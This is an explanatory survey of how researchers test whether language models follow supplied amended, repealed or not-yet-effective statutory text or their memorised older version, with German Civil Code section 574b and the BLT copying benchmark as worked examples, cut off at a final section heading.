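# Amended, repealed and not-yet-effective provisions as a test of language model fidelity to supplied legal text

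## How a provision changes and how a model comes to hold an old version

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, including statutes and the textbooks, judgments, advice pages and forum posts that quote them. People now ask such models legal questions, often pasting in the relevant section. Because legislatures keep changing these sections, a model may have learned one version of a rule in training and then receive another from the person asking. Researchers use amended, repealed and not-yet-effective provisions to measure whether the model's answer follows the wording in the question or the wording from training.

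### The life of a provision

A provision is a single rule in a statute, which may be a section, a paragraph or one sentence. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026), a survey of how legal search systems handle structure and time, lists the events that determine when a provision is in force. A legislature enacts the provision, an official gazette publishes it, and often a waiting period follows before it has legal effect. It then stays in force until a later event ends it. The most straightforward such event is express repeal, but a temporary statute can also expire, a court can declare a provision invalid, and a later rule can displace an earlier one by contradicting it, without naming it.

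An amendment changes a provision's wording but leaves the provision in place. As de Martim points out, an amending statute typically states only the new wording, so readers must apply the change to the old text to find out what the law now is. For example, Germany's Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act of 2024 amended section 574b of the German Civil Code, which deals with a tenant's objection to the termination of a lease, among dozens of other changes. According to Janal, in *Gewerberaummietvertrag in Textform*, one of the Act's aims was to relieve businesses of formal requirements and encourage them to go digital. The entire amendment to section 574b is an instruction to replace the word "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form) in the first sentence. Anyone advising a tenant also needs the consolidated text, which is the statute with all its amendments worked in.

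The federal parliament, the Bundestag, passed the act on 26 September 2024. The Bundesrat's official print of the act as passed, *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), has bracketed blanks in place of many dates because the general start date depended on the day of publication. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the final text, *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), on 29 October, and the act's general start date was the first day of the following quarter, 1 January 2025. For about nine weeks, the new section 574b was therefore enacted and published but not yet in force. Siegmund (2024), a judge lecturing on the section around the time of the vote, explained in *Widerspruch gegen die Kündigung und Fortsetzung des Mietverhältnisses (§§ 574ff. BGB)* that a tenant still had to object in writing but that an email would be enough in future.

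Other parts of the same act take effect on different dates. One change applied retroactively from 1 January 2024. Several took effect during 2025 and 2026, and some, mostly in social security law, take effect only on 1 January of 2027, 2028 or 2030. In December 2026, these last provisions are already published in the gazette but not yet in force.

### Which version governs

A provision can be in force and still not apply to a given event. De Martim separates three questions about any date: what the text was, whether it was in force, and whether it applied to what happened. The 2024 act, for example, rewrote the Fiscal Code's rules on taxpayers' transfer pricing records, and the new wording came into force on 30 October 2024, the day after publication. Under another article of the same act, however, tax offices apply the new wording only from 1 January 2025, so for the two months before that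 they were to keep applying the version in force on 31 December 2022.

New law does not normally apply to earlier events, a principle called non-retroactivity. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* that the applicable version generally depends on when the legally relevant events occurred, not on when the court decides the case. In their example, a guarantee from 2016 leads to a dispute in 2023, after a new statutory framework replaced the earlier law in 2021. The court may have to decide that dispute under the earlier law. The governing version is the one that legally applies to the facts, even if it has been repealed.

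Huang and colleagues mention exceptions in which newer provisions apply to earlier events, either to fill a gap in the old law or to better protect the parties' rights. A legislature can also include a transitional provision, a rule stating which version covers events before or around the change. The 2024 act has many of these, some applying the old version and others the new.

The old wording of a provision can still apply to existing contracts after an amendment takes effect, as it did for commercial leases. Since 2025, text form has been enough for a commercial lease of more than a year. For leases that already existed, the old wording continued to apply up to and including 1 January 2026, unless the parties agreed a change to the lease in the meantime, in which case the new wording applied from that agreement. Arnold (2024) notes in *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete*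 that the new version applies to the old leases too from 2 January 2026, even if the parties have not changed them.

By contrast, the act cut the retention period for invoices from ten years to eight, and applied the shorter period to every invoice whose retention period had not expired by the end of 2024 (banks and insurers had to wait another year). Businesses now have to keep an invoice from 2018, issued when the law required ten years, for only eight. Neither this result nor the previous one can be worked out from a general principle, so a lawyer or a model has to read the transitional provision.

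### What a model stores and what a user supplies

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the training text. The developer then stops changing them. A model's parametric knowledge of a statute is what it can state about the statute from the weights alone. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, so an amendment made after the cutoff does not change the weights.

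A model's training cutoff does not fully determine which version of a provision it learned. The new wording of section 574b was public from late September 2024. The training data of a model with a November 2024 cutoff could have included a handful of documents that gave the new wording as a future rule, and a great many that gave the old rule as current law.

A provision can also reach the model through the prompt, which is everything the model receives when someone asks it a question. A section included in the prompt is the supplied text. A user can paste it in, or software can add it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents and places the results in the prompt before the model answers. Neither method changes the weights, so a model that has stored the old section still has it when given the current one. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two versions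 lead to different answers.

A model may well remember the old version better than the new one, because it learns a phrase better the more often the phrase recurs in training, and people have had years to copy, quote and argue about the old wording. Old copies also stay online. The World Intellectual Property Organization's database of laws still offers *Civil Code (as amended up to Act of July 20, 2017), Germany* (2017). The web page labels it "Superseded Text", but a program that collected only the statute would lose that label. Translations lag as well. The official site Gesetze im Internet warns that its English versions may not change at the same time as the German ones, and a copy of its *German Civil Code* on a server of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization stops at August 2021. Even up-to-date commentary repeats the old rule to explain the new one, as the legal publisher Haufe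 and the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025) both do when describing the change to section 574b.

This argument rests on how training works, and nobody has measured the effect on section 574b. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports a study by Vladika and colleagues in which models often gave outdated medical verdicts, apparently because older literature filled their training data. Age matters only because older law tends to have more text written about it, and a famous reform can soon attract plenty, so repetition need not favour the old version. Huang and colleagues found that models leaned towards the newer law on Chinese cases that straddle the 2021 Civil Code.

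### Three ways to get section 574b wrong

A German landlord who has a legitimate reason, such as needing the flat for family, can end a residential lease by ordinary notice. A tenant for whom moving out would be a serious hardship can object and demand that the lease continue. Section 574b sets the form and deadline for the objection. If the landlord has told the tenant in time about the right to object, the tenant must do so at least two months before the lease ends. If the landlord has not, the tenant can still object at the first hearing of the eviction case. Siegmund explains that if the tenant misses the deadline, the landlord can refuse to continue the lease, and it will usually end.

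Until 31 December 2024 the objection had to be in writing, which in German law ordinarily means a document with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 text form has been enough, so the objection can be an email or any other legible declaration on a durable medium, as long as it names the person making it.

Prior and colleagues included a question on this change in their benchmark of German statutory questions. In it, a tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email on 20 February. The landlord replies that only a letter signed by hand would count. The objection is valid, but the landlord would have been right before 2025.

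*Stale recall* is stating superseded law from memory when no current text has been supplied. To detect it, an experimenter chooses a model whose cutoff precedes the change and asks the February question with no statute in the prompt. A model with stale knowledge will side with the landlord and tell the tenant to send a signed letter. Prior and colleagues call this post-cutoff staleness. It is a serious fault in a legal adviser. In a study of fidelity to supplied text, the memory-only run is a baseline that shows which version the model holds. It does not test fidelity itself, because the prompt contains no text to follow.

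*Memory override* occurs when a model answers from the memorised version of a provision although the supplied text differs. To test for it here, the experimenter asks the same question with the current sentence of section 574b in the prompt. Because this gold-text condition always includes the correct provision, a wrong answer cannot result from a failed search, as it could in an ordinary RAG system that fetched the 2017 text. If the model still answers that a signature is required, memory is the obvious explanation, but the model might also have misunderstood the new term "text form", which sounds like "written form". Also supplying the Code's definition of text form makes a misunderstanding much less likely. The memory-only run then confirms whether the wrong answer matches what the model had memorised.

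*Version-selection error* is applying a version that does not govern the date of the facts. If the email were instead dated 20 November 2024 and the case reached court the following spring, the objection would be invalid. A model that was given both versions with their dates and still accepted the objection would have applied current law to old facts. This is arguably the more dangerous mistake for the tenant, because it makes a defective objection look safe while there may still be time to send a proper one. Prior and colleagues test for it with what they call pre-amendment questions, in which the older version governs and the facts give the date without drawing attention to it. A test meant to isolate the choice of version needs to supply both, since a model working from memory alone might fail because it never stored the older wording.

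The 2024 act has no transitional provision for section 574b, and the reference answer of Prior and colleagues applies the version in force when the tenant declared the objection. On that reading, a tenant who received notice in November 2024 and objected by email in January 2025 objected validly. A model that used the date of the notice instead would get this wrong even if it were given both versions.

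An answer can also be faithful to the supplied text but legally wrong. If a user pastes in only the current section 574b and asks about the email of November 2024, a model that follows the supplied text answers incorrectly, while one that relies on its memory of the old rule answers correctly. An experimenter who wants to count reliance on memory as an error must therefore supply the version that governed the email, or instruct the model to apply the supplied wording whatever the date.

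### Why amended law makes a good test

In many factual conflicts, it is hard to tell whether a model read the document carelessly or relied on what it had memorised. Section 574b reduces this ambiguity. The amendment replaced one word with two and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Because the supplied text is almost identical to the memorised version, a model that skims it, or completes the familiar sentence from habit, will apply the old rule. The gazette records exactly what changed and from when, so there is no dispute about what the supplied text adds. An email that is invalid under one wording is valid under the other, so the model's answer is evidence of which version it used.

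The near-identity of versions also makes retrieval harder. De Martim gives the example of a question about whether the Brazilian constitution contained a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because housing was added to the list of social rights by an amendment in 2000. The successive versions of that article share most of their words, so a similarity search has no principled way to pick the right one unless the store also records dates.

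Most amendments are less useful for testing than this one. The same 2024 act corrects a misspelling of the German word for bills of lading in the Commercial Code, which will never affect the outcome of a case. Test builders have to find changes that alter a right, a deadline or an amount, and then write facts on which the alteration decides the outcome. If the amendment simply changes the answer from yes to no or the reverse, a model can get the question right half the time by guessing. Prior and colleagues therefore scored the reasoning, the provision cited and the version applied separately from the result.

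## Experiments on models whose memory disagrees with a supplied document

Most research on knowledge conflicts concerns simple facts, such as a country's capital or a book's author. Such a fact has one short answer, so a program can check thousands of replies. Tests on amended law follow the same design, and the results for simple facts give a first idea of how often to expect a model to answer from memory instead of the supplied text.

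### The standard experiment

The experimenter first asks a model questions with no document in the prompt, and keeps the ones it answers from memory. The experimenter then asks each of these again with a document that gives a different answer, and counts how often the model repeats the remembered answer, switches to the document's answer or says something else.

The first step matters because a model with no stored answer has no memory that could conflict with the document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a false statement followed by a question about it. When the statement named the wrong author for a book, the smaller models almost never answered with the right one. But several of them could not name a single author in the test even without the false statement, so this result does not show that those models were reading carefully.

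Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, defined the measure that later studies use, the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + answers from the document)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the remembered answer 15 times, the document's answer 60 times and a third answer 25 times. Its memorisation ratio is 15 / (15 + 60), or 20%. The ratio ignores the other 25 answers, which can distort comparisons. A second model with 5 remembered answers, 5 from the document and 90 others would have a ratio of 50%, although it gave the remembered answer only a third as often. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that a low ratio is hard to interpret if the model may never have known the original answer.

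Legal questions often have only two possible answers. If the question is whether a tenant's email objection is valid, a model that misreads the new section 574b and a model that ignores it will both answer no, and both answers count as memory in the ratio. A question with many possible answers separates these errors better. If a model answers that a business must keep its invoices for ten years when the supplied text requires eight, it is probably repeating the old law. Any other wrong number suggests a different mistake.

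### Weighing memory against the document

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe the choice between the two sources as a weighted sum. For each possible answer they take two scores from the model, one from a run without the document and one from a run with it:

total score = λ × memory score + (1 − λ) × context score

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. According to Mohsin and colleagues, λ is high for well-known facts and low when the model is unsure of its own answer, and it also depends on the prompt's wording.

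In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked whether a tenant could object by email in February 2025. Without section 574b in the prompt, it scores "no" at 4 and "yes" at 1. With the current section in the prompt, it scores "no" at 1 and "yes" at 3. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 2.5 for "no" and 2.0 for "yes", so the model answers from memory. If λ is 0.3, they are 1.9 and 2.4, so it follows the document. The totals are equal when λ is 0.4.

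The formula only roughly describes what happens in the network. λ can't be read from the weights, and the score with the document already reflects memory, because the same weights produce it. But the formula separates two causes of memory override. The old answer can win because the memory is strong, or because the document gives the new answer only a small lead. An amended section that differs from the old one by a word or two might well give a small lead, if the model misses the change. Contrastive decoding, one of the proposed remedies, compares the same two runs to strengthen the document's influence.

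### Early experiments with swapped names

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by automatically replacing the answer to a question, wherever it appeared in a matching passage, with another answer of the same type. In one example, they replaced Saint Peter with Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, as the guardian of the gates of heaven. They then tested T5, a language model they had trained to answer questions from a passage. They kept only questions that T5 had answered correctly with the original passage, so their filter did not test memory alone.

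T5 rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases when its training questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and in up to 75% when they came from NewsQA, a set about news articles. The memorisation ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for a version with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion, on questions that were in the training data or whose answers had appeared there.

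This reliance on memory came partly from the model's training. T5 relied more on memory when the passages it was trained with had often lacked the answer, presumably because it had learned that passages were of little use. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports much lower ratios, under 3.6% on Natural Questions and under 8.5% on a trivia dataset, for a system trained with several passages per question. Longpre and colleagues also found that training on the altered passages nearly eliminated the reliance on memory.

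Another of their results seems relevant to deadlines and amounts. When they replaced an answer with something of the wrong type, T5 gave the original answer more often for dates and numbers than for names. When text replaced a number, T5 still gave the original number at least 83% of the time on material close to its training data. But these edits produced nonsense that a sensible reader would also reject, so they don't show that a model would resist a change from ten years to eight.

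The ordinary swaps also made the passages less fluent. Human graders judged 84% of the edited passages fluent, against 98% of the originals. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the resistance of these early models largely to such incoherence, since the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer. It compares this result with an experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which models accepted about 96% of false claims when a fluent, purpose-written passage supported them. The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by giving the same models both kinds of passage.

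### Real documents and outdated memory

In the swap experiments, the model's memory was right and the supplied document was false. The reverse is true when a user supplies an amended section to a model whose training cutoff predates the amendment. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tests this case by selecting questions that models got wrong from memory and supplying real documents containing the right answer.

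The researchers first asked each model questions from six datasets without a document, and discarded those it answered correctly. They also discarded wrong answers that the document did not contradict, such as answers that were too broad. Then they repeated the remaining questions with the document in the prompt. The three open models in their main results, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, kept their original answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

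A model with a low memorisation ratio can still give many wrong answers. On average across the datasets, Llama 2 7B kept its old answer in 1.6% of cases, switched to the right one in 77.0% and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%. Its memorisation ratio on these averages would be about 2%, but the ratio excludes the different wrong answers, which were most of its errors. With artificial conflicts, answering from memory can be the more common error. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, used altered facts on two datasets and found that small open models answered from memory in 13.6% and 16.4% of cases, and misread the document in only 5.2% and 7.1%.

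Kortukov and colleagues then examined the cases in which the model kept its original answer, and noticed that this answer often appeared somewhere in the document. One question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its original answer, Beyoncé. Across the datasets, models were more likely to keep an original answer if it also appeared in the document, by 4 to 11 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 1 to 10 points for the other two models. These differences are large relative to the average failure rate of around 2%.

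To check whether documents that mention the old answer are just harder to read, Kortukov and colleagues added the old answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". This raised the share of old answers from Llama 2 7B on every dataset, in one case from 0.4% to 12.0%. When they instead blanked out part of the old answer wherever the document contained it, the models kept the old answer slightly less often but did not give more right answers overall. The old answer's presence made the models more likely to override the document, but other factors also made these questions hard.

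The instruction that amends section 574b and commentary on the reform contain both the old and the new wording, whereas the consolidated text contains only the new. A user who pastes in the amending instruction or a commentary therefore includes the remembered answer in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to answer from memory instead of following the current wording. The effect could be smaller than in the halftime example, since an amending act explicitly identifies which word is obsolete. Kortukov and colleagues did not test amending acts, so researchers running a legal experiment should at least record which kind of text they supplied.

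### Recent models usually follow the document

Commercial models from 2025 and 2026 accept contradictions much more readily than T5 did. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a one-sentence false claim such as the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the claim came with the question. In another, the model answered first, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false claim.

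| Model | Claim supplied with the question | Claim supplied after the model had answered | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document almost every time. This instruction changed the results more than any other factor in the study.

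The first column somewhat overstates how readily the models abandon what they know, because Jeripity Venkata did not remove questions that the models could not answer from memory. Without a document, they answered only 40% to 62% correctly. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also adopted 98.7% of the claims about the most famous third of the subjects, where they were more likely to know the answer. Fame mattered more once a model had committed to an answer. Both models then accepted about 95% of the claims about obscure subjects and just over 70% of those about famous ones. DeepSeek's figure in the second column is low partly because it hedged about a quarter of the time, giving neither answer.

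A legal conversation can easily resemble the second column. For example, a tenant asks what form an objection must take, the model states the old rule, and the tenant replies with the current section. An experiment that always supplies the section with the first question would not detect any resistance that arises this way.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context compliance" for cases in which a retrieved document determines the answer even though it conflicts with what the model had learned. When given deliberately corrupted passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of questions correctly, and three Claude models scored between 76.0% and 79.4%. When the passages asserted common misconceptions, for example that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.0%.

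Not every error in the first test came from following the corrupted passage. Gemini scored only 44.7% without any passage, so the corrupted passages must still have helped with many questions. Gemini also wrote the corruptions, which may have made them especially misleading to Gemini and easier for Claude. Chen and colleagues stress that accuracy alone does not show which source a model used. A model that answers that knuckle-cracking does not cause arthritis may have detected the false claim in the passage, or it may not have used the passage at all. Legal tests therefore also need the memory-only run, because a model that had already learned the amendment could answer correctly without using the supplied text.

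*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports a related failure on scientific questions. Some models answered a question correctly from memory but got it wrong once a search system supplied documents, and how often this happened varied by model. In law, the equivalent would be a search that returns repealed wording to a model that had learned the current version.

### The task and the wording of the question

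The near-perfect scores with an instruction to use only the document came from an easy task, in which the supplied sentence stated the answer outright. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compared several tasks built on the same conflicts. A contradiction between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but it made every model do worse when the task was to draw a conclusion from the passage, even though the prompt told the model to ignore its own beliefs.

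The largest drop was for GPT-5.2, which scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with it. Some of the contradictions were absurd, such as a claim that a witch's dance party had caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. An amendment is much easier to believe, so the 31-point drop is a poor estimate for statutes, but plausible contradictions also lowered every model's score. For section 574b, answering which form the supplied section requires is close to copying. Answering whether a particular tenant's email was valid requires an inference, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second.

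Sun and colleagues also tested the opposite instruction, to answer from memory and ignore the passage. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. It therefore often failed to ignore a plausible document when told to. In Jeripity Venkata's test, DeepSeek and Llama also often failed to do this, while Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly succeeded. The two experiments used different questions and documents, so they do not show how well such an instruction works in general.

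A model's memory can also interfere with grading, because many researchers use a language model to compare answers with a reference answer. Sun and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's judgments and found that it agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case it rejected an answer that followed the supplied passage, because the passage gave dangerous advice about toothache. A grader that has memorized the old section 574b could mark a correct answer about email as wrong.

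Small changes to a question can greatly change how often a model answers from memory instead of the supplied text. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then either asked for the capital or gave them a sentence to complete. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course". Replacing the false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) made all 31 models more likely to follow the context, though for some the increase was tiny.

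Larger models in this study tended to rely more on memory, as in the T5 experiments, but the pattern varied between model families and the largest model had only 32 billion weights. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant lowered the share of remembered answers by an average of about 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family, but raised it by about 21 in the Ministral-3 Instruct models. A single percentage for a model's "faithfulness" therefore means little without the exact prompt.

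### Changing facts and the inside of the network

Amended laws are facts that change over time, and there is some evidence that models are more likely to keep their remembered answer about such facts when a document contradicts it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is disputed predicted resistance to a contradicting document better than the fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity predicted resistance but the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not. However, those questions mostly concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film, and Jeripity Venkata suggests that this explains why the results differ. If so, the first result is the better guide to amended statutes.

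One proposed reason is that the training data contain contradictory answers, which researchers call intra-memory conflict. A model trained on both versions of section 574b would have this conflict, and it might give either rule depending on the question's wording, even with no statute in the prompt. A legal test that asks only one question from memory may therefore not establish which version the model holds, and using several phrasings is safer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that very few studies have examined such conflicts.

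Researchers have also looked for the point in the network at which a model comes to favour either the remembered answer or the supplied one. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off which answer each layer would favour if processing stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues did this for the capital-city questions. In every model family they tested, the remembered and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

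Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, seem mainly to promote remembered answers, while others seem to promote answers from the prompt. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies the similar problem of outdated programming code, cites experiments in which switching off selected heads changed how a model handled a conflict between the two. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict. Nobody has found a fixed "memory" part of the network that a legal application could turn off.

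### Where amended law fits

Most of an amended provision still matches the model's memory, as in the name-swap experiments. The new text is also genuine and coherent, and the model's memory is out of date, as in the experiments with real documents. Evidence from coherent documents suggests that a recent model will usually follow a supplied section, at least when the section answers the question directly.

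That result may not extend to statutes. A capital-city prompt states the contradiction in a short sentence of its own, whereas a statute may run to many pages, with one changed word in a paragraph whose old wording appeared hundreds of times in the model's training data. The supplied text also rarely states the answer to the user's case, so the model has to find the changed word or number, work out its legal effect and apply it to the facts. It can make errors unrelated to memory at each step.

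The general experiments also fix in advance which source the model should follow, either the document, because the prompt says so, or whichever source is true. In law, the version that applies depends on the date of the facts and any transitional provision, so a model could score perfectly on an ordinary test of context-following and still apply the wrong version, as with the tenant's email of November 2024.

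## Copying tests with small edits to memorised statutes

The simplest legal test of whether a model's memory overrides the supplied text is a copying task. The experimenter makes a tiny change to a statute that the model has probably seen in training, puts the edited text in the prompt and asks the model to copy out the passage containing the change. The model does not have to advise a client, apply the law to facts or choose between versions. If it returns the original wording, that wording did not come from the prompt.

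*BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) builds such a test from the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The benchmark, short for Basic Legal Text, has 11 tasks that a paralegal should get right almost every time, such as finding a line in a witness transcript. A 2024 revision of the paper added newer models and larger runs.

### How the task works

The researchers give the model one or more sections of the US Code and then ask for the exact text of one numbered part. They ask only about parts with no further subdivisions. If section 573(a) contained paragraphs (1) and (2), for example, it would be unclear whether a request for section 573(a) included them.

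Beforehand, a program makes one edit to the requested part, using the first of these rules that fits:

1. Add one to the last number in the text, or subtract one from it. The program never changes 1 to 2 or 2 to 1, because nouns would then have to switch between singular and plural.
2. If there is no number, change the last cross-reference, for example from "(D)" to "(A)".
3. If there is no cross-reference, swap the last "and" for "or", or the reverse.
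4. If there is neither word, swap the last "shall" for "may", or the reverse. This turns a duty into a permission or a permission into a duty.
5. If nothing else works, insert "unless otherwise provided by section 101," at the start.

A 30-day deadline would become 29 or 31 days. The marking program compares the answer with the edited text, ignoring capitals and spacing, and separately counts answers that match the original. No language model does the marking, so a grading model's memory of the statute can't affect the result.

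When a model gives the original wording instead of the edited wording, this is stronger evidence of memorisation for some edits than for others. A model that misreads an edited number could write any number, so it is unlikely to write the original by accident. If the edit swaps "and" for "or", there are only two options, so any slip restores the original. An edit can also make a sentence look like a drafting mistake, which a model might correct without having memorised the statute. The published counts do not separate the kinds of edit.

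### How often the original text came back

In the first version of the paper, Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted 5 unamended answers in 700 prompts, none of them from GPT-4. They found a higher rate in the revision. On 100 of the shortest prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo returned the edited text 77 times, the original text 7 times and something else 16 times. Leaving out the 16 other answers, it gave the original text in 7 of 84 cases, a memorisation ratio of about 8%.

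No other model returned the original more than once in those 100 prompts. Blair-Stanek and colleagues then generated 1,000 new prompts of the same length for four of the models. The last column below gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts in the larger run.

| Model | Original text returned, first 100 prompts | Original text returned, 1,000 new prompts | Plausible range for the true rate |
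|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 44 | 3.2% to 5.9% |
| Claude-2.1 | 1 | 17 | 1.0% to 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| chat-bison-32k (Google) | 1 | 4 | 0.1% to 1.0% |

These are shares of all answers, not memorisation ratios, because the paper does not give the number of correct answers in the larger run.

The two runs show that a count out of 100 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Seven errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. GPT-4o made no such error in the first run and 10 in the second, which is not odd, because a model that returns the old text 1% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never doing so in 100 prompts. Even at a true rate of 3%, the chance of no errors is about 5%.

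### Longer prompts

The benchmark comes in six sizes, for models that can take in 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The longer prompts are filled out with other sections of the US Code, in shuffled order, so the model has to find the right section before copying from it. Three models were tested at every size. Each cell below gives the number of correct answers out of 100, then the number of answers with the original text.

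| Maximum prompt size (tokens) | GPT-4-turbo | Claude-2.1 | GPT-4o | Memorisation ratio, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 77 / 7 | 87 / 1 | 94 / 0 | 3% |
| 8,000 | 71 / 3 | 79 / 4 | 86 / 3 | 4% |
| 16,000 | 58 / 5 | 65 / 4 | 63 / 2 | 6% |
| 32,000 | 36 / 1 | 43 / 3 | 44 / 6 | 8% |
| 64,000 | 16 / 4 | 29 / 4 | 53 / 1 | 8% |
| 128,000 | 12 / 0 | 18 / 1 | 28 / 1 | 3% |

As the prompt grows, correct answers fall from 258 out of 300 to 58. The number of answers with the original text stays between 8 and 11 out of 300 up to 64,000 tokens, then drops to 2. The ratio therefore rises because the models reproduce the right subsection less often. That might mean that memory has more influence in a long prompt, but each row has only about ten answers with the original text, or fewer, which is weak evidence for a trend.

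The bigger problem with long prompts has little to do with memory. Many of the wrong answers were copies of the wrong subsection.

### Copying the same law without an edit

BLT also asks models to copy unedited passages from the US Code. On the shortest prompts, GPT-4-turbo correctly copied 84 of 100 unedited passages and 77 of 100 edited ones. It returned the original text seven times, the same as the difference between the two scores. The other six models' scores on edited text were within four points of their scores on unedited text, and two of them did slightly better on the edited text.

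Across all prompt sizes, the models together copied unedited text correctly 1,804 times out of 2,900 and edited text 1,767 times out of 2,900. The edit lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy on amended text would blame memory for many errors that the models also make on unedited text. Moving the question from the end of the prompt to the beginning had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4's score from 93 to 82 both with and without the edit.

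### Statutes made of nonsense words

Another control uses newly generated statutes, which no model can have memorised, so any copying error must have another cause. The same three researchers introduced it in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). A program writes statutes in the numbering style of the US Code but fills them with invented words. It can vary the number of alternatives in each definition and the number of levels of definitions. In one example from BLT, section 5217 defines a "cleight" as any "baitisolist" or any "roussiont", and its subsections define those two words using further invented words.

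On the shortest prompts, GPT-4-turbo copied only 63 out of 100 nonsense passages correctly, and Claude-2.1 copied 71. Both did better on unedited federal law, with 84 and 87, while GPT-4 scored 97 on nonsense and 93 on real law. The difference between a model's two scores does not measure memory. Familiarity may help a model copy a real statute, but nonsense statutes are also harder to navigate because nearly every line has the same form.

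The nonsense passages also contain no edits, so they can't show how often a model would restore the original wording by accident. An experimenter could measure this by making BLT's edits to a statute enacted after the model's training cutoff and counting how often the model produced the pre-edit wording.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested nine open models with a comparable three-way design outside law. The models turned short database entries about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some entries were true, some were false because a program had swapped in other real names or dates, and some were about fictional things. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness to the entry was 0.05 points lower for false entries than for true ones, and 0.03 points lower for fictional ones. More than half of this small drop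 therefore also occurred with fictional entries, for which the models had no facts to remember. In individual cases, models still replaced facts in the entry with remembered ones. Llama 4 Scout, for example, gave the Battle of White Mountain its real date, 1620, although the entry gave 2013.

These scores came from a grading model, Kimi K3. With a different grader, which agreed less well with human markers, the penalty for false entries was 0.18, more than three times as large. BLT uses exact matching, so its scores don't depend on the choice of grader.

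### Whether the models knew the original

BLT has no run in which models answer from memory alone. Blair-Stanek and colleagues assume that every model has seen the US Code, which is free of copyright and available on several websites, but a model may not have memorised a section it has seen. In their earlier paper, they asked GPT-3 to recite 530 randomly chosen sections. It never produced one exactly, and it often gave the gist of a different section in convincing statutory language.

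They also gave GPT-3 the text of those sections and asked where it came from. GPT-3 named both the correct title (a main division of the Code) and the correct section 13% of the time. Of nine sections central to personal income tax, it correctly identified eight, presumably because people write about them so much.

BLT draws on almost 44,000 sections, many of them obscure. If GPT-4-turbo had not memorised most of them, its error rate for famous provisions could be much higher than its 4.4% across the whole Code. GPT-3's failure to recite sections does not rule this out, because later models may have memorised more. Continuing a familiar sentence that is already in the prompt is also easier than reciting one from its section number.

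### Copying a rule and applying it

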